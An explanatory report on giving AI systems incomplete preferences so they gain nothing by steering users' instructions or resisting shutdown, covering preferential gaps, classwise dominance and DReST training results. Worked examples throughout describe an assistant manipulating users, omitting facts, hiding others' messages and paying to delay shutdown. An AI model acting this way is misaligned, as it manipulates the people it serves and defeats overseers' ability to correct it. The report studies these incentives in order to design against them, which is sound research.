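# Specifying which influences on human preferences an AI should leave unranked

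## What does it mean to leave an influence unranked?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Researchers often describe an AI as an agent with preferences over outcomes, and ask which preferences its designers should give it. But an AI also changes the people it works for. An assistant that answers questions alters what its user believes, and over months it may alter what the user enjoys, expects and asks for. If the AI ranks some of those changes above others, it has an incentive to cause the ones it ranks higher, and manipulating the user may be the easiest way to do so.

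Some proposals would remove the AI's motive to steer people's instructions or preferences by giving it incomplete preferences. Such an AI ranks two outcomes only when people's instructions or preferences develop the same way over time in both. When they develop differently, the AI has no preference between the outcomes, so it has nothing to gain by steering them. The idea and most of the definitions come from work on how to build an AI that lets people switch it off.

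### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. The definition doesn't require the agent to feel or judge anything. The options can be single actions or trajectories, which are complete courses of events that the AI's actions could lead to, including what happens to the people involved.

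An agent can lack a preference in two ways, and a small experiment separates them. Take two options between which the agent has no preference, improve one of them slightly, and see whether a preference appears. Thornley calls such an improvement a sweetening, so the experiment may as well go by the name of the sweetening test. His first example is a pair of identical envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. Add a fourth bill to one envelope and anyone will take that one. This is indifference: a lack of preference that any small improvement to one option breaks. His second example is a choice between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown. At some pair of salaries a person has no settled choice between the two, and one more dollar on either salary does not settle it. This is a preferential gap: a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to either option. (Thornley's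 own definition is a little looser. It also counts small worsenings, and it asks only that the lack of preference survive some change of either kind.)

Utility numbers can represent indifference but not a preferential gap. Suppose a person has no preference between the accountant's career (A) and the clown's (C), and still has none when the clown's career comes with an extra dollar (C+), but prefers C+ to C. No numbers can represent this pattern, because A's number would have to equal both C's and C+'s, while C+'s was higher than C's. Preferences with such a gap are called incomplete, and Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that no real-valued utility function can represent an agent that has them.

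Human gaps tend to be narrow. Thornley grants that adding a billion dollars to the clown's salary would give most people a preference. He wants an AI to have gaps where no improvement to either option, however large, would create a preference between them. He sees no reason to think that gaps have a maximum possible size, and thinks training experiments could test this.

### Why an AI gains by changing its instructions

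*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to instructions. It starts from the claim that most AI systems so far have worked like tools. A theorem prover, for example, runs until it finds a proof or runs out of time. It has no representation of the person who started it, so it cannot try to change that person's mind. Many AI companies, however, want general assistants that keep running from one task to the next and understand the world well enough to represent their users.

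The obvious way to build such an assistant is to let its reward depend on the context, meaning the instruction or goal that a person has given it and that is in force at the time. Write R(s, c) for the reward that the AI receives in state s of the world under context c. While one context lasts, this works as intended: the user sets c, and the AI pursues whatever R(·, c) rewards. But an AI that operates across contexts also has to value whole trajectories, and the natural way to do that is to add the rewards up:

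U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

The quantity that the AI maximises now depends on the contexts c₁ to c_T as well as the states. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence whatever it can to raise the sum, including the user's instructions.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check every citation in a long manuscript. The best the assistant can do earns a reward of 4 per step, while formatting the bibliography is easier and would earn 10. Over two steps, checking citations earns 8. If the assistant instead spends part of the first step convincing the user that the citations are probably fine and only the formatting needs attention, it might earn 3 in the first step and 10 in the second, for a total of 13. If the attempt lowers the first step's reward by k and raises the probability of the switch by q, the expected gain is 6q − k. With k = 1, the attempt raises the expected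 total if q is greater than 1/6. After the switch, the assistant also has a reason to keep the user from going back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. It arises even though R, in this example, rewards only doing what the user asked.

A designer might try to balance the rewards by cutting the figure for formatting from 10 to 4, so that both instructions offer the same reward. This works only while the best possible work on the citations is worth exactly 4. If that figure drops to 3 because half the cited books can't be obtained, the assistant gains by moving the user to formatting, and if it rises to 5, the assistant gains by keeping the user on the citations. Thornley proves a general result of this kind about shutdown, and the proof carries over to instructions. Let h₁ and h₂ be two trajectories under the hard instruction, where the AI prefers h₂ because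 it does the work better there, and let e be a trajectory under the easy instruction. Suppose the AI's preferences are complete, so that every lack of preference is indifference. If the AI is indifferent between e and h₁, then it prefers h₂ to e, because it prefers h₂ to h₁. If it is indifferent between e and h₂, then it prefers e to h₁. It can therefore be indifferent between e and at most one of h₁ and h₂. If there are a hundred grades of work under the hard instruction, the AI must rank at least ninety-nine of them above or below e, and any of those can give it a reason to favour one instruction over the other.

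Some researchers use a method called utility indifference, which adds a term to the agent's utility function that adjusts so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as carrying on. Thornley and colleagues object that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, and so has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down safely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not rule such methods out. They claim only that designers have another option, which is to give up completeness.

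### Ranking only within a fixed schedule of contexts

Their remedy groups trajectories that have the same schedule of contexts, meaning the same instructions in force, in the same order, each taking effect at the same time. The AI ranks all the trajectories within a group against each other, and can use summed reward to do so. It has a preferential gap between any two trajectories from different groups. Four trajectories from the manuscript example show the effect.

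| Trajectory | Instructions at steps 1 and 2 | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careful check of the citations | citations, citations | 8 |
| Careless check of the citations | citations, citations | 5 |
| Persuasion, then careful formatting | citations, formatting | 13 |
| Persuasion, then careless formatting | citations, formatting | 9 |

An AI that maximises U ranks these in the order 13, 9, 8, 5. Under the remedy, it prefers 8 to 5 and 13 to 9, and has no preference in the other four pairs. Raising the 13 to a thousand leaves those four pairs unranked, which is how the sweetening test distinguishes this arrangement from a well-chosen balance. The assistant still has every reason to do careful work on whatever the user has asked for. The ranking also doesn't depend on who caused a switch, so it is the same whether the user drops the citation check for his own reasons or the AI talks him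 out of it.

A comparison class is a set of trajectories that the AI ranks completely against one another but not against trajectories outside the set. The class rule assigns each trajectory to a comparison class, and so determines the unranked region, which is the set of all pairs of trajectories between which the AI has a preferential gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a class rule that groups trajectories by their schedule of contexts. They expect an AI built on this rule to show no reliable disposition towards some contexts over others. This does not guarantee that the AI will never steer, because much depends on how it picks among options that it does not rank.

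The construction comes from Thornley, whose class rule is even simpler. His AI has preferences only between trajectories of equal length. Length is the time until somebody presses the shutdown button, and "never" counts as a length too. An AI that makes money for its owner would prefer earning three dollars before a shutdown at noon to earning two dollars before a shutdown at noon. It would have no preference between either of these and earning a million dollars before a shutdown at midnight. The instruction rule generalises Thornley's rule, because shutdown amounts to a switch from a context that yields reward to one that never does.

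Experiments on training such gaps have so far dealt only with length. Thornley and colleagues placed simple agents in gridworlds, small mazes where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay the end of the run. They grouped the runs into long series and reduced the reward for any length the agent had already chosen more often than its even share. The agent could not tell one run in a series from another, so it could not plan to alternate lengths. Its best policy was to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as that length allowed, and the agents learned roughly this policy. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. A summary with the same title includes a test outside the training conditions, in which the models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown came. Before training, Qwen accepted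 the loss with a mean probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. An agent that fully met Thornley's condition, along with a few companion assumptions, would never accept such a loss, so these models moved closer to the condition without meeting it. There is less evidence for instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues remark that the earlier training scheme may not apply to switches of context, and that nobody yet knows how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale.

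The equal-length rule also has a drawback. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a gridworld in which a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventional agent presses it and collects both coins within reach. An agent trained to be neutral about length presses it only some of the time, no matter how many coins the longer run would bring. Thorstad argues that longer trajectories are often better for good reasons, and that an agent that cannot prefer them does less good than it could. The same problem arises with instructions. If a user gives a confused instruction and would be far better off correcting it, an AI under the schedule rule has no preference for the trajectory in which the user does so.

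The equal-length rule also does not deal with manipulation in general. Suppose two trajectories end in shutdown at the same hour, but in one the AI has deceived its owner into an unwise purchase. The rule lets the AI rank them because they are equally long, and the AI may rank the deceitful one higher. Thorstad notes that the researchers who first posed the shutdown problem, in 2015, listed refraining from manipulation and deception as a separate requirement from tolerating shutdown.

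### Two reasons for a gap

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons for building an AI with gaps, faithfulness and safety, and the two ask for different gaps.

To represent people's preferences faithfully, an AI must leave unranked what they leave unranked. People hold values that they cannot weigh against each other on one scale, and an AI that ranks the outcomes anyway will promote some of them before the person has formed any view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention an AI that steers people into particular careers because its designers programmed it to regard those careers as best. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how training can cause this problem. Developers commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers from a language model, with no way to say that the answers are incomparable.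 Someone who has to choose may pick one answer today and the other next week, and an AI that learns from those choices will treat her as irrational, when in fact her values don't rank the two answers.

Leaving an influence unranked makes an AI safer by removing its motive to exert that influence, and this hardly depends on whether the person is undecided. Even if the user with the manuscript knows that he wants the citations checked, and so has no gap in his own preferences, the AI has a gap between the two schedules so that it gains nothing by changing his mind.

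The difference affects how wide the gap should be and how long it should last. A mirroring gap should close when the person decides, or when one option improves so much that she would no longer hesitate. A gap that removes a motive has to stay open in both cases, because it is meant to prevent steering even when the reward for steering is large. A designer can also want one kind without the other. Benavoli and colleagues use incomplete preferences to represent what people cannot compare, but for shutdown they propose a strict order of priority, in which obeying the shutdown instruction outranks any amount of success at the task. Deciding where to put the unranked region is mainly a problem for gaps that remove a motive, because the designer cannot copy them from the gaps people already have.

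### What the designer wants to leave unranked

An AI can change two things in a person, their instructions and their cognitive state. A person's cognitive state is everything in them that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An influence is any difference that the AI's behaviour makes to either, measured against a baseline. The baseline is the course that the person's cognitive state would have taken without the AI's action.

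The designer wants manipulation in the unranked region, so that the AI has no motive for it. Manipulation is influence that wrongs or misuses the person, though philosophers dispute what makes it so. The designer wants useful information, honest persuasion and ordinary side effects to stay outside that region, so that the AI can still prefer informing people to leaving them ignorant and can get on with its work. Legitimate influence is influence that the AI should remain free to exert, and sometimes have a motive to exert. It is hard to write a class rule that separates legitimate influence from manipulation.

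The rule that sorts trajectories into classes can be too coarse or too fine. If it puts all trajectories into one class, preferences are complete again and the AI again has a motive to manipulate people. If any difference in anyone's cognitive state separates two trajectories, almost every trajectory is alone in its class, because even two differently worded answers leave a reader with slightly different thoughts. The AI then ranks almost nothing and is useless. A workable rule has to fall between these extremes and specify which changes count, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones.

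Six cases give the problem some detail.

- A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks an assistant to order ibuprofen. The assistant warns that the two together can cause serious bleeding, and the user cancels the order. The warning changed the instruction, so the schedule rule puts the warned and unwarned trajectories in different classes and leaves the AI with no preference for giving it. The designer wants a strong one.
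- A trainee lawyer asks for help with applications to law firms. In the course of it the assistant gives her a sound argument about what she values in a working day, and she decides to teach instead. Most designers would want the AI free to make the argument. Whether they would want it to prefer that she end up in a classroom is much less clear.
- A pupil wants only to pass an examination, and a tutor's lessons make him enjoy mathematics. His instruction never changes, so the schedule rule leaves good and dull lessons comparable. A rule that separated trajectories by what people enjoy would take away the tutor's reason to prefer the good ones.
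- A novelist receives warm praise for every draft and comes to accept weaker chapters. Here too the instruction stays the same, so under the schedule rule the two courses remain ranked. If the AI's reward depends on how satisfied she is, flattery pays.
- A user asks which of two flats to rent. Everything the assistant tells him is true, but it mentions the damp in one and leaves out the noise in the other, and he takes the noisy one. A prohibition on false statements would not touch this.
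- A user grows used to answers within seconds and loses patience with books and slower colleagues. The AI did not aim at this, and almost any prompt service would have had the same effect. Yet it is a real change in what she wants, and a class rule that counted it would leave the AI unable to prefer a prompt answer to a slow one.

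## How does an AI act when its options are unranked?

A class rule settles which trajectories an AI compares with one another, but not what the AI does when it must choose between two that it doesn't compare. On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent that lacks a preference between two options sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. So if the assistant with the manuscript could choose directly between a future in which the user keeps to the citations and one in which it talks him into formatting, it would sometimes talk him into formatting. The lack of a preference removes the AI's motive to manipulate the user, but doesn't forbid manipulation.

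### Comparing options class by class

An agent with no preference about when people shut it down might likewise resist shutdown at random. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) replies that capable agents almost always choose between lotteries, which spread probability over many trajectories, rather than between single trajectories. Whatever it does, a competent agent gives every possible shutdown time some probability, because if it gave a time zero probability, no evidence could ever persuade it that shutdown was coming then. Resisting may lower the chance of an early shutdown from 0.99 to 0.01, but not to zero, so the agent can compare resisting with not resisting separately for each shutdown time.

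Thornley's rule for choosing between lotteries is Timestep Dominance, and his 2025 paper includes a closely related rule called Neutrality. Timestep Dominance applies to two lotteries, X and Y, that give some probability to all the same shutdown times. If the agent likes X at least as well as Y conditional on each shutdown time, and likes X better conditional on at least one of them, it reliably chooses X. The probabilities of the shutdown times don't affect the comparison.

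Thornley derives this rule for agents with gaps from two conditions. The first extends the gaps from trajectories to lotteries, so the agent has no preference between lotteries that cover different shutdown times. The second is that the agent won't give up something it values to shift probability between things it doesn't rank. He illustrates this with an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the customer's flavour and the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours keeps the dollar, whether that lack of preference is indifference or a gap. Resisting shutdown has the same form whenever it uses up something the agent values, because the agent gives that up to make one shutdown time likelier than another.

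Nothing in the ice cream argument depends on the unranked items being shutdown times, so the rule extends naturally to schedules of contexts. Write V(X | k) for the expected value of option X given that the trajectory falls in comparison class k. Suppose that X and Y both give some probability to the same classes. Then X classwise dominates Y if

V(X | k) ≥ V(Y | k) for every class k, and V(X | k) > V(Y | k) for at least one.

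An AI that follows classwise dominance never takes an option that another available option dominates, and it picks at random among the rest. This report extends the rule to contexts. Thornley's proofs cover only shutdown times, so someone would have to check that their assumptions also hold for instructions.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, the user who asked for a citation check switches to the easier formatting task with probability 0.2 if the assistant doesn't try to persuade him. The assistant's work is worth 4 if he doesn't switch and 10 if he does. Trying to persuade him raises the probability of a switch to 0.8 but takes time from the work, which lowers its value by 1 whether or not he switches.

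| Option | Probability of a switch | Payoff if he doesn't switch | Payoff if he switches | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Effort | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 7.8 |

An AI that maximises expected reward makes the effort, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8 is more than 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. An AI that follows classwise dominance never makes it, because the effort does worse in both classes. It yields 3 instead of 4 if the user doesn't switch, and 9 instead of 10 if he does. Larger payoffs after a switch don't change this. If they rise to 1,000 without effort and 999 with it, the effort's advantage in expected reward grows from 2.6 to 596.6, but the effort is still dominated.

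Thorstad compares agents of this sort to a man who argues against paying his taxes. The man reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases he would rather have kept the money, so he shouldn't pay. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. An AI under classwise dominance likewise ignores how its actions affect the user's instructions. This is by design, since an AI that ignores how it changes the odds of a switch has no reason to change them.

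Thornley admits that the oversight also makes such an agent reckless. In his example, an agent can earn its owner a dollar honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down soon after, or steal two dollars, with a 99% chance. If it survives, it earns another hundred dollars either way. Honest work earns 100 dollars on average and theft only 3, but the agent steals because theft pays a dollar more for any given shutdown time. An assistant under classwise dominance could likewise take a shortcut that improved its work slightly under every schedule but made the user far more likely to abandon the manuscript.

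Thornley answers that the owner can shut the thief down and retrain it, because the thief won't resist. That is a fair answer for shutdown, but a weaker one for influence on people, because retraining the assistant doesn't restore the user's interest in his manuscript.

### Influence that costs nothing

The effort in the example was dominated only because it reduced the payoff. Suppose the assistant can raise the probability of a switch from 0.2 to 0.8 by wording a reply differently. The payoff is still 4 without a switch and 10 with one, so neither wording dominates the other. The rule leaves the choice open, so over many conversations the AI will sometimes pick the manipulative wording and talk some users out of their projects. An AI that maximised expected reward would do worse, because it would pick that wording every time (8.8 against 5.2).

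Thornley thinks that an agent will rarely be able to resist shutdown without using time, energy or computing power that it could put towards its goals. This seems right for copying itself to another server, but much less convincing for conversation, where an honest paragraph and a slanted one take about the same effort to write. The slanted one may even take less. The assistant that advised on the two flats had one less sentence to write because it left out the noise. If a shorter answer is worth slightly more to the AI whichever flat the user asks it to pursue, the slanted answer dominates the full one, and the AI gives the slanted answer every time.

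Thornley discusses a similar accident, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He recommends installing several buttons, so that an agent is unlikely to block them all by chance. Designers could partly copy this by having a second system check advice for omissions, but they would also need to specify which omissions matter.

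A subtler failure occurs when the influence changes which people end up in each class. Suppose half the users of the citation service are determined scholars who answer queries promptly, so that checking their citations is worth 6, while checking the other half's is worth 2. If the assistant makes no effort, a fifth of each group switches to formatting, and the average payoff among those who stay is 4, as before. If it makes the effort, all the less determined users switch and so do three-fifths of the scholars, or 80% of users overall. Everyone who stays is a scholar, and the payoff among them is 6 − 1 = 5.

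The effort lowers the payoff from each user by 1, but it raises the payoff from 4 to 5 conditional on no switch. It no longer does worse in both classes, so classwise dominance doesn't rule it out. Thornley considers a related case, in which an agent treats having resisted and survived as evidence of its power. He argues that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence, so an agent motivated by such evidence would make only feeble attempts. That argument doesn't help here, because the payoff rises only if the persuasion works well enough to sort the users.

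Dominance also leaves open many choices that have nothing to do with manipulation. For example, the assistant might spend a few minutes learning the publisher's formatting style in case the user switches. This helps in the class where the user switches and hurts in the class where they don't, so neither option dominates. Thornley handles such cases with a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utilities across shutdown times and ignores how its action changes their probabilities. The equivalent for instructions is to give each class a fixed weight. With weights of 0.8 for no switch and 0.2 for a switch, preparation that loses 0.1 in the first class and gains 1 in the second is worth 0.12. The AI therefore prepares for a switch but doesn't try to cause one, because its actions don't change the weights.

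Fixed weights would also reject the original effort, 4.2 to 5.2. But they recommend the effort in the scholars' case, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8. A designer could avoid this by comparing payoffs person by person, holding the kind of user fixed. The AI would then have to estimate what would have happened with the same user if it had kept quiet.

### A warning that costs something

The user on warfarin who orders ibuprofen presents the opposite problem. Suppose the order goes through with probability 0.95 if the assistant says nothing and 0.1 if it warns him. Placing the order promptly is worth 5, and if he cancels, the assistant's remaining work for him is worth 2. The warning delays everything a little, which lowers the value by 1 in either case, to 4 if the order stands and 1 if he cancels. Silence dominates the warning because it is worth more whether or not he cancels.

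The arithmetic has the same form as in the manuscript example. In both, the AI could spend something to make a different instruction more likely, but classwise dominance forbids it. The rule doesn't depend on whether the change would be good for the user. Even if the value of the cancelled order rose to a million because cancelling saved the user's life, the AI would still have no reason to spend anything to make cancelling more likely.

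The remedy is to reward the warning under the instruction already in force. "Order ibuprofen" can mean "order it, and tell me about any serious danger first". Suppose telling the user is worth 3. Both schedules begin under this instruction, so the AI earns the 3 whether or not he cancels. Warning now yields 7 and silence 5 if the order stands, and warning yields 4 and silence 2 if he cancels, so warning dominates silence. The AI warns because warning is part of the job, and it gains nothing by pushing the user towards either decision.

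Much depends on what earns the 3. If the AI only has to state the danger, it can put the warning in a paragraph that nobody reads. If the user has to understand the danger, the AI has an incentive to change his beliefs, which the schedule rule permits because his beliefs are not part of the schedule. A reward for cancellation itself would work differently, because it would arrive in only one of the two classes. A designer who adds rewards for informing people also has to specify which information earns them. The trainee lawyer's assistant is a harder case than the pharmacist's, because few people who ask for help with applications are also asking to hear arguments against the career.

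### Penalties and prohibitions

A designer could instead penalize the AI whenever it manipulates anyone. In the worked example, the penalty must exceed 2.6 to stop the manipulation, or 596.6 if the payoff after a switch rises to 1,000. If a monitor catches only half the attempts, both figures double. Setting the penalty therefore requires an estimate of how much the AI might gain, and that estimate is most likely to be wrong when the AI finds an opportunity nobody foresaw.

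A prohibition rules out manipulative options however much the AI would gain from them. It applies even where the AI would lose nothing by manipulating the user, a case in which classwise dominance leaves the choice open. But the AI still has a motive to influence the user. An assistant that expects 10 from formatting and 4 from citations gains if the user switches from citations to formatting, so it will favour the most effective influence that the prohibition doesn't cover.

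Both methods also need someone to define manipulation first. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility, or openness to human correction, as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Whoever enforces that requirement has to decide what counts as inappropriate. Thornley makes a similar point about training an agent to be averse to resisting shutdown. Avoiding early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't, so the aversion depends on complicated facts about what people want. By contrast, the length of a trajectory depends only on when the shutdown signal arrives. A log of instructions is almost as easy to read, although it doesn't show why an instruction changed.

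Penalties can also give the AI a reason to control who else influences people. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 20 points for any outcome in which the user has been manipulated, whoever did it. A persuasive colleague has a 0.3 chance of manipulating the user, and the assistant can prevent this by hiding the colleague's messages, which lowers its score by 1 point. Hiding them reduces the expected penalty by 6 points, for a net gain of 5. The assistant now has a motive to cut the user off from other people, and the motive grows with the penalty.

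A strict order of priority, like the one Benavoli and colleagues propose for obeying shutdown instructions, would make this worse if a designer applied it to manipulated outcomes. Even the smallest reduction in the chance that somebody manipulates the user would then outrank all the assistant's other work.

The gap removes the AI's reason to hide the colleague's messages. If the colleague's success would show up as a change in the user's instructions, the futures with and without it belong to different classes. Hiding the messages loses 1 in each class, so it is dominated. For the same reason, the AI has no motive of its own to protect the user from a swindler. The user would have to ask for protection or already have it in his instructions. A designer can also remove the reason to hide the messages by restricting the penalty to the AI's own acts, though the AI may then gain by getting somebody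 else to persuade the user.

The methods work better together. Thornley observes that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown makes resistance somewhat worse for the AI, so his dominance rule applies in more cases. Penalties for manipulation work the same way. Without a penalty, an AI that maximises expected reward gains 3.6 by using the slanted wording, so a penalty must exceed 3.6 to deter it. Under classwise dominance a penalty of 0.01 is enough, because the slanted wording then has payoffs of 3.99 and 9.99, compared with 4 and 10 without it. The designer no longer has to estimate the AI's gain, but still has to recognise the manipulation. Manipulation that the monitor misses goes unpenalised, and a mistaken penalty of 0.01 is enough to stop an honest warning that would otherwise not reduce the AI's payoffs.

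### Training an AI to leave lengths unranked

All this assumes that someone can build an AI with the right gaps. The one method with experimental results is the one from the coin-collecting gridworlds, which lowers the reward for repeating a trajectory length. Thornley and colleagues call it DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". In run i of a series, collecting a coin of value c earns the agent

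λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen its present length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length.

With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an even split after ten runs would be five of each. If the agent has chosen the long run eight times, the reward for another long run is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the reward for a short run by 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same before this adjustment, and Thornley and colleagues proved that an even split then yields the most reward.

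Their first agents learned in one gridworld at a time. Cullen and colleagues tested whether the pattern carries over to new ones. They used the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and A2C to train agents on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 built from designs the agents hadn't seen. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chose the same length, to 1, for an even split. Agents with ordinary rewards scored 0, while the DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the agents with ordinary rewards. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

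The language-model experiments used written tasks instead of gridworlds. In a typical prompt, the task was to write a policy memo, and the model had four options: a better or worse memo by the normal shutdown time, or a better or worse memo with extra time. After training on 2,048 such prompts, the models were tested on 500 prompts about other kinds of task. The mean probability that Qwen3-8B chose a longer run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and both it and Llama-3.1-8B almost never chose a worse result over a better one when the run length was the same.

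The most important test here has the same structure as the worked example. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech and has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the speech would score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, in which case it would score 9. The model can spend time changing those chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores would drop to 3 and 8. Classwise dominance rules this option out because it lowers the score at each shutdown time by 1, even though it raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5.

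Before training, paying to shift the odds was Qwen's most probable answer on 59% of such prompts and Llama's on 53%. After training, the figures were 0.6% and 0%, so a model that always gives its most probable answer would almost never pay. But the mean probability of paying only about halved, so a model that samples its answers according to their probabilities, as deployed models often do, would still pay in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The training prompts had contained no uncertainty about shutdown, so the models partly extended what they had learned to a new kind of choice.

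Cullen and colleagues also ran a control in which influencing shutdown carried no penalty. The trained Qwen influenced shutdown about half the time, close to the random choice that the theory predicts. The trained Llama tended not to influence shutdown, even when doing so improved the score at every shutdown time. Under the rule, it should influence shutdown in that last case, so Llama seems to have learned something closer to leaving the shutdown time alone than to lacking a preference about it, though this may look good for safety.

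The experiment closest to manipulation comes from an earlier version of the study. Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer raised the expected reward but lowered the reward at each trajectory length. Models trained with ordinary rewards chose to do it 91% of the time. DReST models did it 47% of the time, which is about what choosing randomly between the two options would produce. An agent that followed the dominance rule would never have done it.

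None of these experiments trained an AI to leave instructions unranked, and there are reasons to doubt that the method carries over to switches of context. The number of classes grows much faster with switches of context, since a task of ten steps has ten possible lengths but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible schedules if there are two possible instructions at each step. The method also needs at least a rough figure for m, the best result available in each class, which is harder to estimate for a citation check than for coins in a small maze. In one gridworld, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied the value of a coin that the agent could reach only on long runs. The agent leaned towards short runs when that coin was worth a tenth as much as the coin on short runs, and towards long runs when it was worth ten times as much.

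The third reason is that the AI would practise steering its user. A DReST agent varies its lengths by pressing the delay button about half the time. To vary its schedules, an assistant would have to change its user's instructions in about half the cases where it was certain to succeed, and training would reward it for this. The designer would then rely on it to stop once outcomes became uncertain and steering meant giving something up. Using simulated users would keep the practice from harming anyone, but the results for Qwen and Llama suggest that the habit might not disappear completely.

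### Do the gaps close when the AI plans ahead?

Even if training successfully creates a gap in an AI's preferences, the gap may not last. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent that has gaps and plans ahead has reason to close them, and Gillen takes a similar view. If they are right, an influence that the designer left unranked could become ranked without further training.

The manuscript example shows how this could happen. Suppose the assistant doesn't yet know whether it can get the cited books, and each outcome has a probability of one half. It will choose between keeping the user on a citation check and moving him to formatting, and steering him loses no value. The citation check is worth 8 if the books are available and 5 if they aren't. If the assistant picks at random in both cases, the user checks citations half the time, and those checks are worth 6.5 on average. If it instead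 commits in advance to citations when the books are available and formatting when they aren't, the user still checks citations half the time, but those checks are always worth 8. Formatting is worth the same under either policy, so the commitment classwise dominates picking at random.

An assistant that follows this plan reliably chooses the good citation check over formatting, and formatting over the poor citation check. By the behavioural definition, it now prefers some schedules to others, and it steers the user towards whichever task it can do well.

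The first of Thornley's two replies concerns money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent with something worse than it could have had for nothing. An agent with gaps in its preferences might trade the good citation check for formatting, and then formatting for the poor check. Some philosophers conclude that such an agent should complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can make a plan and stick to it, for instance by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Petersen's rule for sequences of choices also prevents such losses without requiring complete preferences. These replies show that an agent needn't lose anything by keeping its gaps, but not that it would pass up a better plan, such as the one in the example.

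Thornley's second reply more directly addresses such plans, which he calls "managing the news". In his example, an agent can build a robot that will delay shutdown on its behalf if a coin toss goes well. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings conditional on late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.33 dollars, and leaves them at 2 conditional on early shutdown, so an agent that is neutral about shutdown builds it. But if the robot costs a dollar, the earnings become 2.33 and 1, and the agent is better off without it in both cases. The agent also needs a way to bind itself before the coin toss. Once the coin has landed, resisting shutdown has a disadvantage and no benefit that a neutral agent counts, so without the robot it would not resist.

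For influence on people, this reply depends on the assumption that steering takes effort or resources. The assistant needs no robot if it can remember its plan and choose its words accordingly. The training method offers some protection, because each series of runs repeats a single environment. An assistant that always kept its user on citations when the books were available would lose reward for repeating itself in that environment, even if it balanced this by choosing formatting elsewhere. Experimenters could test whether an assistant trained this way would still adopt such a plan in a new situation where it had time to think ahead. The published tests have so far given models one choice at a time.

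## Which changes in which people should separate outcomes?

Even if an AI keeps its preference gaps when it plans, it still has a motive to exert every influence that its class rule leaves out. The schedule rule separates trajectories only by changes in people's instructions. A designer who also wants to protect what people believe, enjoy or value has to decide which changes in these put two trajectories in different classes, and whose changes count. For both decisions, the designer needs a model in which people can change.

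### A model in which the person changes too

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

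- S, the states of the world;
- Θ, the cognitive states that the person could be in;
- A, the AI's actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a reward function for each cognitive state θ, which scores a step as a person in that state would.

Every reward function scores every step, including steps when the person is in some other state. The model can therefore represent what someone thinks now about an action the AI will take after changing his mind. The summed reward in the manuscript example couldn't do this, because it scored each step only by the instruction in force at that step.

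In one of their examples, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them puts him in an influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to his natural one. In his natural state, he scores a step with conspiracies at −100 and a step without them at 10. In his influenced state, he scores a step with conspiracies at 100. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracies totals 0 (−100 + 100), while doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, showing them totals 100, while doing nothing totals 30, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

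Suppose a designer puts two trajectories in the same class only if Bob's cognitive state takes the same course in both. The AI then has no motive to convert him. But each action in this example fixes Bob's next state, so three steps give eight trajectories, each in its own class, and the AI has no preferences among them. If it picks one at random, there is a 7/8 chance that it shows Bob conspiracies at least once.

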